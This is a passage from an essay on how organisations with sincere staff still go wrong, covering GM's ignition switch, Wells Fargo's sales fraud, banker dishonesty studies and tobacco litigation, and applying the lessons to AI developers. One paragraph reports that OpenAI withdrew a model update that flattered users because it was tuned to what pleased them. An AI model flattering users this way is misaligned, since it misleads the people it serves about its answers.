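Some dispute that GM's failure was mostly muddle. Valukas, who worked for GM's board, reported no cover-up, but Jennings and Trautman call the affair an elaborate cover-up. In *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas*, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) accused him of constructing a corporate defence against criminal charges and omitting evidence that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. At a June 2014 hearing, House subcommittee chairman Tim Murphy asked whether GM's lawyers had deliberately withheld information in earlier lawsuits (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016). In 2015, GM forfeited $900 million in a deal with federal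 prosecutors that let it avoid a trial.

According to Valukas, DeGiorgio told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch, when he had, so he is a poor example of a well-meaning person led astray by his organisation. But his lie can't explain why people who knew that the cars were stalling in traffic left the problem unresolved. His concealment and GM's organisation can both be part of the explanation, since one person's secret lasts much longer in a company where nobody is responsible for finding the cause.

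### Safety problems with other names

GM failed to act partly because of how its engineers described the problem. They thought a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road, so they treated stalling as a matter of "customer convenience". MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounts that once they had classified it this way, they paid it less attention and let cost influence the repairs they considered.

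Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick named this kind of process "ethical fading" in 2004. People lose sight of the moral side of a decision and treat it as a question of business or engineering. They stop seeing safety as part of the question, often because they have found a more comfortable word for what they are doing, so they don't weigh it against the cost. Mason's request that Lund change hats may have had the same effect by inviting him to treat the launch as a different kind of question.

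Ethical fading can make a company's stated values useless without anyone rejecting them. GM's employees told Valukas that "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant", and also that "cost is everything". They could believe both because they applied the first only to problems labeled as safety issues. An engineer who would never have refused to pay for a safety repair could refuse to pay for a repair labeled as a convenience.

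After hitting a pothole in 2005 and losing power at 45 miles per hour, one GM employee wrote to several engineers and managers to suggest a "big recall", and described a customer on the motorway with children in the back seat. It is much harder to call a loss of power an inconvenience while picturing that customer.

The label doesn't explain everything. Valukas found that the engineers who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 didn't know that the airbags would fail, so part of the problem was that they misunderstood how the car worked. The evidence for fading is stronger later on, when people were dying in crashes and GM's staff still showed no urgency. A euphemism alone is weak evidence of fading, because every technical field has its jargon. The evidence is stronger if a company keeps using the mild word after learning something that makes it inaccurate.

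### What the company rewards

Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* describes organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but promote them for their research. A company wants something that is hard to measure, so it rewards something easier to measure. The employees who respond to the rewards get promoted, and in time they set the targets for everyone else. At the bank Wells Fargo, staff under pressure from sales targets opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for.

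Safety is especially easy for well-meaning people to neglect because its benefits are mostly harms that don't happen. When an engineer delays a launch by a month, the company sees the lost time but often never finds out whether the delay prevented a disaster.

Buyers can create the same problem for their suppliers. When NASA chose a company to build the shuttle's boosters in 1973, its evaluators ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design, development and verification. Thiokol won because it was cheapest. NASA's officials thought its technical weaknesses would be easy to correct, and they praised the joint with two O-rings as an innovation that would help keep costs down. A more expensive bidder might not have built a safer joint, but companies had to compete on price to win the contract.

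One can find out what a company rewards by comparing how it treated people who delayed a product with how it treated people who shipped one on time. Bonuses and promotions are better evidence than a statement of values, though outsiders rarely see them.

### Convenient conclusions

People also reason differently when they have something to gain from the answer. They look for mistakes in arguments they dislike and accept other arguments more quickly. They may believe everything they say, because the bias affects their beliefs.

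The psychologist Albert Bandura studied a related process, moral disengagement, in which people keep their principles but reinterpret their actions so that the principles no longer seem to forbid them. ESMT Berlin's *Beyond “bad apples” and “crooked executives”* describes a manager at the German engineering company Siemens who took part in its bribery and said he had been protecting thousands of jobs. Engineers at Volkswagen who helped cheat emissions tests could similarly tell themselves that efficient diesel cars were good for the climate.

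These justifications are particularly dangerous in an organisation with a cause because they appeal to something decent. ESMT Berlin lists conditions that may help such reasoning spread through a group, including strong loyalty, close-knit teams and leaders whom everyone admires, all of which most organisations want. The list is still hypothetical, with little data behind it, but it should make us hesitate before treating an idealistic workforce as a safeguard.

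An AI developer's staff might reason that the technology is coming anyway, that their company is more careful than its rivals, and that it must therefore stay ahead of them. These beliefs are convenient for the company but could still be true, so a single case proves very little. It is more suspicious if a company considers many different questions over several years and always concludes that it should do what it already wanted to do.

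### When the doubters leave

A company's workforce can also become more confident on average without any employee becoming more confident, if doubters leave at a higher rate than their colleagues. In another invented example, 30 of a company's 100 employees doubt that its plans are safe. Each year, 40% of the doubters and 10% of the other employees leave, and the company hires nobody.

| | Doubters | Others | Doubters as a share of staff |
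|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| After one year | 18 | 63 | 22% |
| After two years | 10.8 | 56.7 | 16% |
| After three years | 6.5 | 51.0 | 11% |

The doubters fall from 30% of the staff to about 11%, although nobody has changed their mind. Hiring slows this decline but doesn't prevent it. If the company replaces everyone who leaves, and 30% of its recruits are doubters, the share still falls to about 16% after three years. In practice, people who doubt a company's plans are probably less likely to apply to work there.

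These percentages can understate the effect on meetings. If the company in the table picks five employees at random for a committee, the chance that none of them is a doubter is about one in six at the start and more than half after three years. The chief executive could then truthfully report that support for the company's plans had risen and that most committees were unanimous.

Readers of a survey like that should ask how many participants in the earlier one still work there. High turnover among safety staff is a warning sign only if it exceeds turnover elsewhere in the company, and people also leave because they are tired or for better pay. Doubters can also lose their influence without resigning. Boisjoly was still in the room when Thiokol reversed its recommendation, and he said nothing when the call resumed.

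### Sincere leaders at an AI company

The participant in the 2025 dispute about Anthropic who thought coordinated deception very unlikely also listed six ways well-meaning leaders could still act against the company's mission. Most of these ways correspond to something that happened at NASA or GM.

| How sincere leaders could go wrong | Closest mechanism |
|---|---|
| They hold mistaken or biased beliefs about what would help the mission | Self-serving reasoning |
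| They report events selectively, without feeling that they are deceiving anyone | Self-serving reasoning |
| Less committed employees act without enough oversight | Divided responsibility, rewards for the wrong thing |
| They haven't stopped to think about how a decision affects part of the mission | Ethical fading |
| They pursue a good goal incompetently | None of these; the company lacks ability |
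| Things get dropped for complicated reasons in a large organisation | Divided responsibility, bad news that doesn't travel upward |

The commenter expected all six items on the list to happen to some extent and thought the important question was how much. The list leaves out normalisation of deviance and the departure of doubters. On departures, the commenter pointed out that Anthropic employs many people who left OpenAI in protest, and thought they would make a conspiracy hard to sustain. That seems right, but their presence is less reassuring about the six items, because people who left one company over its conduct can still be biased about their own company's.

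There is some direct public evidence for three of these mechanisms at AI developers, all of it from OpenAI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, which would be a clear case of information failing to travel upward. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has disputed her recollection. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model update because it flattered users too much. By the company's own account, some of its testers had felt that something was slightly off, but it launched the update anyway because users in trials liked it. This resembles Kerr's problem, since OpenAI wanted the model to be helpful but relied on a measure of how much it pleased users. Several researchers have also resigned from OpenAI over safety, but this doesn't show that people with safety concerns leave faster than their colleagues.

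Normalisation of deviance, divided responsibility, ethical fading and self-serving reasoning are all plausible at an AI developer, but much harder to establish from outside. An accident alone wouldn't show that a company had normalised deviance, for instance, because one would also need to know which warnings it had already tolerated, and why. The Rogers Commission had sworn testimony and NASA's internal memos, and Valukas's team collected more than 41 million documents. Without that kind of access, outsiders would probably see no sign of these problems even if a developer had them, so seeing none should do little to reassure them.

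## How much misconduct comes from the firm and how much from the people in it?

The Challenger and General Motors investigators could reconstruct what happened inside each organisation, but not what the same people would have done elsewhere. Researchers can sometimes find this out in finance, because American regulators keep misconduct records that follow advisers from job to job, and economists have run experiments on bank staff. One large bank also spent years acting on the theory that its trouble came from a few dishonest employees.

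### Wells Fargo and the 1%

Every year, the retail division of the American bank Wells Fargo raised its targets for how many products, such as checking accounts and credit cards, its branches should sell. People in the division called these targets "50/50 plans" because its leaders expected only half the regions to meet them, according to the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four of its independent directors produced with an outside law firm. Managers received daily rankings. In January, staff faced higher daily targets in a campaign called Jump into January, and some held back new accounts from December so that they would count toward January's targets.

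Some employees met the targets by opening accounts without the customer's permission. The bank also checked whether customers put money into new accounts, so staff would move money into them from the customer's other accounts. Consultants found about 1.5 million deposit accounts that employees might have opened and funded in this way between 2011 and 2015. The bank later reviewed a longer period and raised its estimate of potentially unauthorised accounts of all kinds to 3.5 million.

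The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016, or roughly 1% of the division's staff each year. John Stumpf, the chief executive, found the figure reassuring because it seemed to mean the other 99% were behaving properly. "This is not systemic," he wrote to a colleague in May 2015. But the 1% included only people the bank had caught. If, hypothetically, it caught one offender in five, then 5% of the division's staff were cheating each year.

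Stumpf's theory that a small group of dishonest people caused the problem also fits poorly with what happened after the dismissals. Firing those people should have reduced misconduct, but allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. Allegations per employee nearly tripled, even though dismissals and resignations over such misconduct rose faster. New offenders could have replaced the old ones, since at least 30% of the division's staff left each year from 2011 to 2015. That might have kept the rate from falling, but it doesn't easily explain why the rate nearly tripled.

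Over the same years, the share of new accounts that customers put money into fell from about 90% to below 80%. After the bank eased its targets in 2013, that share climbed above 95% and allegations declined. We would expect this if the targets were to blame, but the bank also began watching its staff more closely in 2013, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the easier targets.

The law firm read 1,341 records of employees who had been dismissed or had resigned after an investigation. Many said they had cheated because of sales pressure, and few mentioned bonuses. They had an obvious reason to blame their bosses. Still, only nine accused a district manager of explicitly ordering misconduct, which suggests senior managers rarely needed to give such an order.

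Individual managers at Wells Fargo made a difference. California and Arizona had far more suspect accounts per employee than other states, even though the division's leaders set targets for the whole country. In Arizona, Pam Conboy took her region from last to first in the sales rankings within two years, partly by having managers call branches several times a day. But her bosses held her up as a model and sent other regional leaders to study her methods, so her influence is hard to separate from the firm's.

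The directors concluded that the root cause was a distorted sales culture and a performance management system that pressured staff to sell. They also blamed the bank's decentralised structure, which gave the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, too much freedom. In 2004, Tolstedt had written to Stumpf to warn that a bank that paid its staff for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". That August, an internal investigator reported that employees felt they had to cheat to keep their jobs, and recommended reducing or scrapping the targets. The report reached several senior people but apparently not Tolstedt or the board.

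The California State Assembly noted that the four investigating directors who reached this verdict included the board's chair and the chair of its Risk Committee. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that the directors had largely ignored the board's central role. The directors did admit that the board should have pressed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt and should have demanded more detailed plans from management, but an outside investigator might have gone further.

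Regulators punished both the bank and its executives. Wells Fargo paid $185 million in September 2016 (6abc, *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings*, 2017) and $3 billion in 2020 to settle federal criminal and civil investigations. The board took more than $180 million in pay from senior leaders. Stumpf accepted a lifetime ban from banking in 2020, and Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. In 2018, the Federal Reserve also barred the bank from growing until it improved its governance and risk management, a cap that Reuters (2026) called the first of its kind. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025 and ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026, after two outside reviews of the improvements.

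The branch targets can't explain everything that went wrong at Wells Fargo. Reg Report's *Fed drops 2018 Wells Fargo enforcement order* (2026) describes separate orders against the bank for continuing to charge hundreds of thousands of car-loan borrowers for insurance after they had bought their own. Trouble in a second line of business suggests the bank had a wider problem with its controls.

### Are bankers dishonest, or only at work?

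We can't tell from a case study like this whether banks make people dishonest or attract people who already are. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) reports an experiment on this question with about 200 bank employees, 128 of them from one large international bank. Each person tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results. They knew in advance which side would win on each toss, and each win could earn them $20. Nobody could catch an individual lying, but an honest group should report about 50% wins.

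Before tossing, some of the employees answered questions about their work at the bank, and the others answered questions about everyday matters such as how much television they watched. At the large bank, the group asked about everyday matters reported 51.6% wins, which is consistent with honesty. The group asked about work reported 58.2%. If nobody lied to their own disadvantage, that group reported about one losing toss in six as a win.

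The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so the groups should have been equally honest on average, and the kind of person who goes into banking can't explain the difference. The team also ran the experiment with employees from other industries, who didn't cheat more after thinking about their jobs, and with students, who didn't cheat more after seeing questions related to banking. The students' results make it less likely that the mere thought of money caused the difference. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the business culture in banking weakens the norm of honesty.

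That is a big conclusion to draw from a short questionnaire. If both groups at the large bank had been honest and equal in size, chance alone would typically have made their results differ by about 2.8 percentage points. The actual difference was 6.6 points, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The control group's honesty also doesn't show that banking attracts ordinary people, because people who chose banking may differ from others in how readily they set honesty aside when they think of themselves as being at work.

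In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment with bank employees elsewhere. Inverse reports that they tested 148 people at a bank in the Middle East and 620 at a bank in Asia, and found no significant increase in cheating among those who had been thinking about work. The Asian sample was large enough that an effect as big as the original one should have stood out clearly, because with 310 honest people in each group, chance would typically produce a difference of only 1.3 points.

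Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to let researchers in, and that the new study had tested commercial banks, while their own bank did trading and investment. They have a point about access. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, Rahwan's team approached 27 institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed. But if the effect depends on the bank, their own 2014 result is about one bank's culture and doesn't show what banking as a whole is like. Rahwan agrees that culture may vary a great deal between banks.

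### Where offenders go next

Records of real misconduct also vary widely between firms. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) studied all US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, but at some of the largest firms the figure was above 15%. Roughly a third of those with records had offended more than once. Egan and colleagues reported in a 2016 draft that advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

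About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those found another job in financial services within a year. If those who kept their jobs stayed in the industry, about 72% of offenders were still working in finance a year later (50% plus 44% of 50%). The new employers tended to have worse misconduct records and to pay less. Egan and colleagues call this "matching on misconduct". *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) notes that clients often move their money with an adviser who changes firms. This may help to explain the pattern, since a new employer may find an adviser with a good client list worth hiring despite a bad record.

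Misconduct was most common at firms that served retail customers, and in counties with less education, older populations and high incomes. Egan and colleagues think some firms may specialise in misconduct and serve customers who are unlikely to notice it, while others use a clean reputation to attract more sophisticated customers. If so, a bad firm can survive for years alongside good competitors.

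This is the best evidence that some firms end up with worse people, but it doesn't show where those people's misconduct started. An adviser with two offences may have been dishonest before joining either firm, or may have learned misconduct at the first and then moved to a second that tolerated it. Offenders would cluster at certain firms in either case.

### What happens when firms merge

The brokerage Stratton Oakmont became notorious for fraud before regulators expelled it from the industry. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, report that many of its advisers moved to other firms, where their new colleagues soon began committing similar frauds. The newcomers may have taught them, or the firms willing to hire from Stratton Oakmont may already have employed people with loose standards or been about to lower their own. Gerken calls the second possibility the "birds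 of a feather" explanation in University of Kentucky's *Gatton prof finds financial fraud can be contagious*.

To separate the two explanations, Dimmock and colleagues studied mergers between advisory firms, which gave advisers new colleagues they hadn't chosen. Suppose firms A and B merge, and both have offices in Denver and Tampa. Several of firm B's Denver advisers have misconduct records, but none of its Tampa advisers do. After the merger, firm A's Denver advisers share an office with offenders and its Tampa advisers don't, although both groups had the same employer before the merger and still do.

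The researchers then compare the conduct of the two groups after the merger. If firm A had always hired careless people, that would affect both offices, as would new bonuses, a weaker compliance department, or the upheaval of the merger. None of these can therefore explain a difference between Denver and Tampa, and executives are unlikely to have arranged the merger because of who worked in one office. To make the same comparison across many mergers, statisticians use merger-firm fixed effects, which compare only advisers who came from the same firm in the same merger.

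*How one bad employee can corrupt a whole team*, the researchers' account of their own study, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports that advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if they met new colleagues with a history of it. The researchers estimate that each case of misconduct leads, on average, to another 0.59 cases through its influence on co-workers. The 37% increase is relative to a low starting rate. If 10 in 1,000 advisers would otherwise have committed misconduct, about 14 would do so after meeting such colleagues.

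A local problem in Denver that affected both firms' advisers could also explain the result. So could closer monitoring, if compliance officers watched the Denver office more because of the records there and so caught more offenders. Monitoring seems the less serious concern because the effect was stronger between advisers of the same ethnicity. People who share a background probably spend more time together, but it's hard to see why compliance officers would catch more offenders in those pairs. We can't tell from the design what the advisers learned from each other. They may have adopted looser morals, picked up a technique, or noticed that a colleague had broken the rules and kept his job.

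The directors' report on Wells Fargo describes a similar pattern, though it has no comparison group. The bank's investigators found that bad sales techniques often spread when employees who knew them moved between branches. One branch manager on the East Coast, for example, had learned to sell products in misleading bundles while working on the West Coast.

### Apples, cases and barrels

Finance could be unusual, so research on other workplaces is useful too. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) is a meta-analysis of more than 30 years of studies. It found that people's traits (the "apples"), features of the decision, such as how badly someone could get hurt (the "cases"), and features of the organisation, such as its ethical climate (the "barrels"), all predicted unethical choices.

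People made fewer unethical choices if they reasoned about morality in a more developed way, were less manipulative, felt in control of what happened to them, were less relativistic about ethics, and were happier in their jobs. Most of the individual correlations were modest. Even a trait with a correlation of 0.3 would account for only 9% of the variation between people. In organisations, having a written code of conduct made no detectable difference by itself, but enforcing one did.

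Several factors were better predictors of what people did than of what they intended to do. Kish-Gephart and colleagues took this as a sign that some unethical acts are impulsive rather than deliberate. Someone's sincere account of their intentions may therefore be a poor guide to how they will act under pressure.

However, the meta-analysis doesn't separate selection from influence. If staff at firms with a poor ethical climate behave worse, the climate may have changed them, or bad people may have created the climate.

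### Telling the explanations apart

A firm could have more misconduct than its rivals because it attracts worse people, because it makes people worse, or because its systems get bad results from ordinary people. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when people move between firms or the rules change.

| Explanation | An offender moves to a clean firm | The firm replaces offenders but keeps its targets | The firm changes its targets but keeps its staff |
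|---|---|---|---|
| It attracts worse people | The person keeps offending | Misconduct falls until similar recruits arrive | Little changes |
| It makes people worse | The person may keep offending for a while | Newcomers learn from those who remain | Misconduct falls slowly |
| Its systems get bad results from ordinary people | The person mostly stops | Newcomers offend as often | Misconduct falls quickly |

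The evidence for the second explanation is the most convincing, because the merger study comes closest to randomly assigning people to dishonest colleagues. There is also strong evidence that offenders end up together, but weaker evidence that they were worse people before their first offence. The main evidence for the third explanation is Wells Fargo, which kept its sales targets, replaced thousands of people and saw misconduct grow. But this case has no comparison group, and some staff were learning from each other as well as responding to the targets. Researchers could separate the last two explanations by following former Wells Fargo employees to banks without sales targets. If they stopped cheating at once, the targets were probably the main cause.

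None of this shows what share of misconduct comes from the firm and what share from its people, and there may be no such figures. Suppose that, in a given year, 1% of ordinary people commit misconduct at a good firm and 4% at a bad one, while the rates for less scrupulous people are 2% and 12%. If the less scrupulous people at the bad firm worked at a good one instead, their rate would fall by 10 percentage points. If ordinary people replaced them at the bad firm, the rate would fall by 8. These reductions add up to 18 points, more than the original 12, because much of the misconduct required both a bad firm and people willing to go along with it.

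The financial evidence is about people who broke clear rules and usually gained from it. An engineer who approves an inadequate safety test may break no rule and gain nothing, so we shouldn't expect the 37% figure or the pattern of rehiring to apply to an AI developer. The third explanation seems the most likely to apply, since it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

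## How did courts judge the tobacco companies, and how does the law judge a firm apart from its staff?

A court deciding whether a company committed fraud has to determine who meant to deceive. When the US government sued the cigarette manufacturers for decades of false statements about smoking, their own files showed that people inside the companies knew smoking caused disease. But the manufacturers argued that nobody had shown that any particular person lied.

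In 1953, the presidents of five American tobacco manufacturers met to plan a response to growing worry about the health risks of smoking. The public statements began on 4 January 1954, when their companies and several growers' and warehouse associations ran an advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), in more than 400 newspapers. They said that there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not injurious to health. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", pledged money for research, and set up a committee to oversee it. They promised that a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would run the research, with advice from scientists who had no stake in the industry.

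Some of what the tobacco companies said in 1954 was defensible. In the trial judgment in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Kessler (2006) accepted that scientists had reached no consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she found that the companies' public denials of a link between smoking and disease were false even in the 1950s, because they recognised the link in internal documents. They went on calling the link an open question for more than forty years.

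The D.C. Circuit's appeal judgment, *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), describes much of the evidence. William Farone, a scientist who spent 18 years at Philip Morris, testified that he had never spoken to a scientist there who denied that smoking caused disease. When he discussed the research with executives, they talked about how to respond and didn't dispute the science. The companies also sold "light" cigarettes as a reassuring choice, even though they knew that people who switched to them tended to puff harder or smoke more to get the same nicotine, and so took in more tar than the advertised figures suggested.

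Philip Morris had hired Farone in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette. Meeting him might have reassured an outsider about the company. The outsider would have judged Farone correctly but would still have been wrong to trust the company's public statements. Kessler also rejected one of the worst accusations, finding that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

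### Did anyone have to lie?

The government brought its civil case in 1999 under RICO, a law Congress wrote mainly with organised crime in mind. After a nine-month trial with almost 14,000 exhibits, Kessler found that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. This kind of fraud requires specific intent, so someone must have meant to deceive.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *US Post Trial Brief* (2005) offered two ways to meet this requirement. One was to establish a company's intent by combining what its employees knew and intended. Suppose a chemist at a cigarette company knows that nicotine is addictive, and a publicist who has never met the chemist sincerely tells reporters that it isn't. On this theory, the company may have lied even though neither employee did. The other way was to show that particular employees at each company intended to defraud.

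The appeal judges doubted that the first theory was sound. They reasoned that a company acts only through its employees, so a court has to look at the state of mind of the people who made, ordered or approved the statement. They didn't need to settle the point because Kessler, though she sometimes used the language of collective intent, had also found that senior executives knew their statements were false or misleading. The judges upheld her verdict on that basis.

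Some evidence about individuals was direct. In 1971, Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, said on television that cigarettes posed no hazard to pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier. The vice-president for public relations at the Tobacco Institute, a trade group, warned its president in writing that people might accuse the industry of "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes", and that a court might agree.

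Most of the evidence was circumstantial. The judges said a court may infer intent when a company's research repeatedly points to a conclusion, its staff accept that conclusion in internal memos, and a senior executive then publicly denies it. The court doesn't need proof that the executive read a particular memo. The judges added that knowledge was so widespread in these companies that the executives had at the very least shown reckless disregard for the truth, which was enough.

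This reasoning works well for tobacco because the health effects of cigarettes were central to the business, so it is hard to believe that the people running it hadn't heard about them. It would work much less well for General Motors' ignition switch, because investigators found only one engineer who knew the part was substandard.

R.J. Reynolds (2010) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that nobody associated with the companies had been found to have said anything they believed was false. The Court declined to hear it, according to the Surgeon General's history of tobacco litigation. Reynolds' claim is hard to reconcile with Kessler's finding that some representatives knowingly made false statements. But the Cullman example shows only what he had been told. He may have talked himself out of believing it, in which case smokers were no better off than if he had lied.

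### Would they do it again?

Before ordering the companies to change their behaviour, Kessler had to decide whether they were reasonably likely to break the law again. This question is more relevant to trust than intent is, because it concerns what a company will do next. She found that they were likely to do so because they were still making misleading statements at the time of the trial, their business gave them continuing opportunities to make more, and they still had leaders with long ties to them.

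The companies replied that their settlement with 46 states already restrained them. Kessler was unconvinced because they had not fully complied with it, the states could not vigorously enforce all of it, and parts were about to expire.

The order did not cover one manufacturer, Liggett. It had taken part in the scheme but later admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, restricted its advertising, and helped the federal and state governments in their cases against its rivals. Kessler also noted that Liggett sold discount cigarettes with little consumer advertising, so it had fewer chances to mislead people. Liggett's admission was informative because it went against the company's own interests, and a company that planned to keep denying the danger would have had good reason not to make it.

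In 2004, during the lawsuit, the court found that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers had broken both the company's own policies and an order to preserve documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The court fined the company $2.75 million.

The verdict came 52 years after the Frank Statement, and smokers waited years more to benefit from it. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, but they did not have to start running them on cigarette packs until November 2018, or posting them in shops until 2023, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*. By the time a court establishes that a company is untrustworthy, most of the harm may already be done.

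### Six ways to attribute a crime to a company

The tobacco judges used the usual American rule, employer liability, under which a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court approved this rule in 1909, in a case about a railway whose managers had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. Under it, a court can convict a careful company because one salesman ignored his training. It can also acquit a badly run company because no single employee did enough to be guilty.

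English law traditionally required someone much more senior. In *Tesco v Nattrass*, a supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheaper packs, and charged a customer the full price. The store manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held in 1971 that Tesco was not to blame for his mistake, because a branch manager was not part of the company's "directing mind", the few people at the top whose thoughts count as the company's own.

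The directing-mind rule favours large companies, whose top people are far from the work. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sailed from Zeebrugge with its bow doors open in 1987, 193 people died. The official inquiry found that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. But a manslaughter prosecution collapsed because prosecutors could not show that any one sufficiently senior person was guilty. In 2018, English courts dismissed fraud charges against Barclays, holding that even its chief executive and finance director had not been its directing mind for the deals in question.

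Parliament has since extended the rule through the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which makes a company guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the business. This would cover many people whom the old rule left out, though courts will have to decide what counts as a substantial part. The Crime and Policing Bill, which was still before the House of Lords at the start of 2026, proposed covering all crimes, but prosecutors would still need to identify a senior manager who committed the offence.

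American courts have occasionally gone further by adding together what different employees know. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 from a branch of the Bank of New England, using several smaller cheques each time. The bank had to report withdrawals of that size, but it reported none until a grand jury began asking about them. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers charged with helping to hide his transactions.

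In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, the trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would make it a criminal for having poor internal communications. Bownes (1987) answered for the appeal court that large companies divide up their knowledge, and can't plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee had all of it.

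To convict the bank, the jury had to find that it not only knew the rule but also broke it wilfully, either because an employee did so or because the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. There was evidence for both. A former teller testified that one head teller had chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer", and other staff suspected that he was a bookmaker. So the case is a less clear example of a guilty company with innocent employees than the verdicts suggest. It also fits with the tobacco appeal better than it first seems to, because the tobacco judges doubted that courts could add up employees' intentions, which is different from adding up what they know.

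Under section 12.3 of Australia's federal Criminal Code, a company itself has the intention, knowledge or recklessness that a crime requires if it authorised or permitted the crime, even tacitly. Prosecutors can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager. They can also show that the company had a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The Code defines culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or the relevant part of it. A company can therefore be guilty despite having a written rule against the offence, if its staff know that nobody follows the rule. However, culture is hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt, and prosecutors have rarely used the provision.

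Britain has also made it a crime for companies to fail to prevent bribery (since 2011), helping others to evade tax (since 2017) and fraud (since 1 September 2025). The fraud offence applies only to large organisations. If an employee or agent commits fraud to benefit the company, the company is guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. For example, if a large AI developer's sales director lied to British customers about a model's test results to win a contract, the developer could be guilty even if no other executive knew. However, a company with detailed manuals may persuade a court that its procedures were reasonable even if they did little to prevent fraud.

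These legal tests can give different answers about the same conduct. Suppose it is a crime for an AI developer to knowingly give a regulator false test results. An evaluator at the company finds that a model can help with cyberattacks and files the result. The executive who signs the report to the regulator never sees that result and sincerely believes that the tests found nothing.

| Test | Is the developer guilty? |
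|---|---|
| Employer liability | No, because no employee both knew the result and made the false statement |
| Directing mind | No, because the executive did not know |
| Senior-manager attribution | No, for the same reason |
| Collective knowledge | Perhaps, if it was also flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duty |
| Corporate culture | Perhaps, if its culture tolerated careless reporting |
| Failure to prevent | No, because nobody committed an underlying crime |

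Four of the six tests clear the company because everyone in it was honest. That may be right for criminal law, since a conviction is a serious condemnation. Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, thinks the law doesn't go far enough here and proposes that a company can be reckless because of its structure. Either way, an acquittal under one of those four tests would give the regulator no reason to trust the developer's next report.

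### What do prosecutors ask about a company?

American prosecutors have a practical way to judge an organisation. When they decide whether to charge a company, and how severely to treat it, they consider its compliance programme, meaning its arrangements for preventing and detecting crime. The Justice Department's criminal division publishes its questions in *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which it revised in September 2024. There are three main ones:

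- Is the programme well designed?
- Is the company applying it earnestly and in good faith? In other words, does it have enough resources and power to work?
- Does it work in practice?

The second question asks about good faith, which the guidance immediately treats as a matter of resources and power rather than character. In more detailed questions, prosecutors ask whether compliance staff can go directly to the board, and how their pay, rank and resources compare with those of other departments. They ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected. They also ask whether employees can report problems without fear, and whether managers lose pay over misconduct they should have prevented. For past failures, they ask whether the company found the root cause and whether it missed earlier chances to catch the problem.

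Most of these questions also apply to an AI developer if "compliance" is replaced with "safety" and "deal" with "launch". A company with sincere staff could fail them badly, for instance if its safety team has never managed to delay anything. A company can also do well on some questions and badly on others. Wells Fargo would have done well on discipline, because it dismissed thousands of employees, but badly on root causes, because it kept its sales targets.

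The guidance has no pass mark, and prosecutors apply it to each company's circumstances. They can demand documents and interview witnesses, whereas a customer usually has to take the company's word for the answers. A developer that wants credit for a good programme could give examples that outsiders can check, such as the date of a launch it postponed and what its safety staff had found.

### Are AI developers like tobacco companies?

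The most obvious difference is that the tobacco companies denied the danger, while AI developers often announce it. In 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI developers also regularly publish research on their own models' failures, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy of sowing doubt about the risks.

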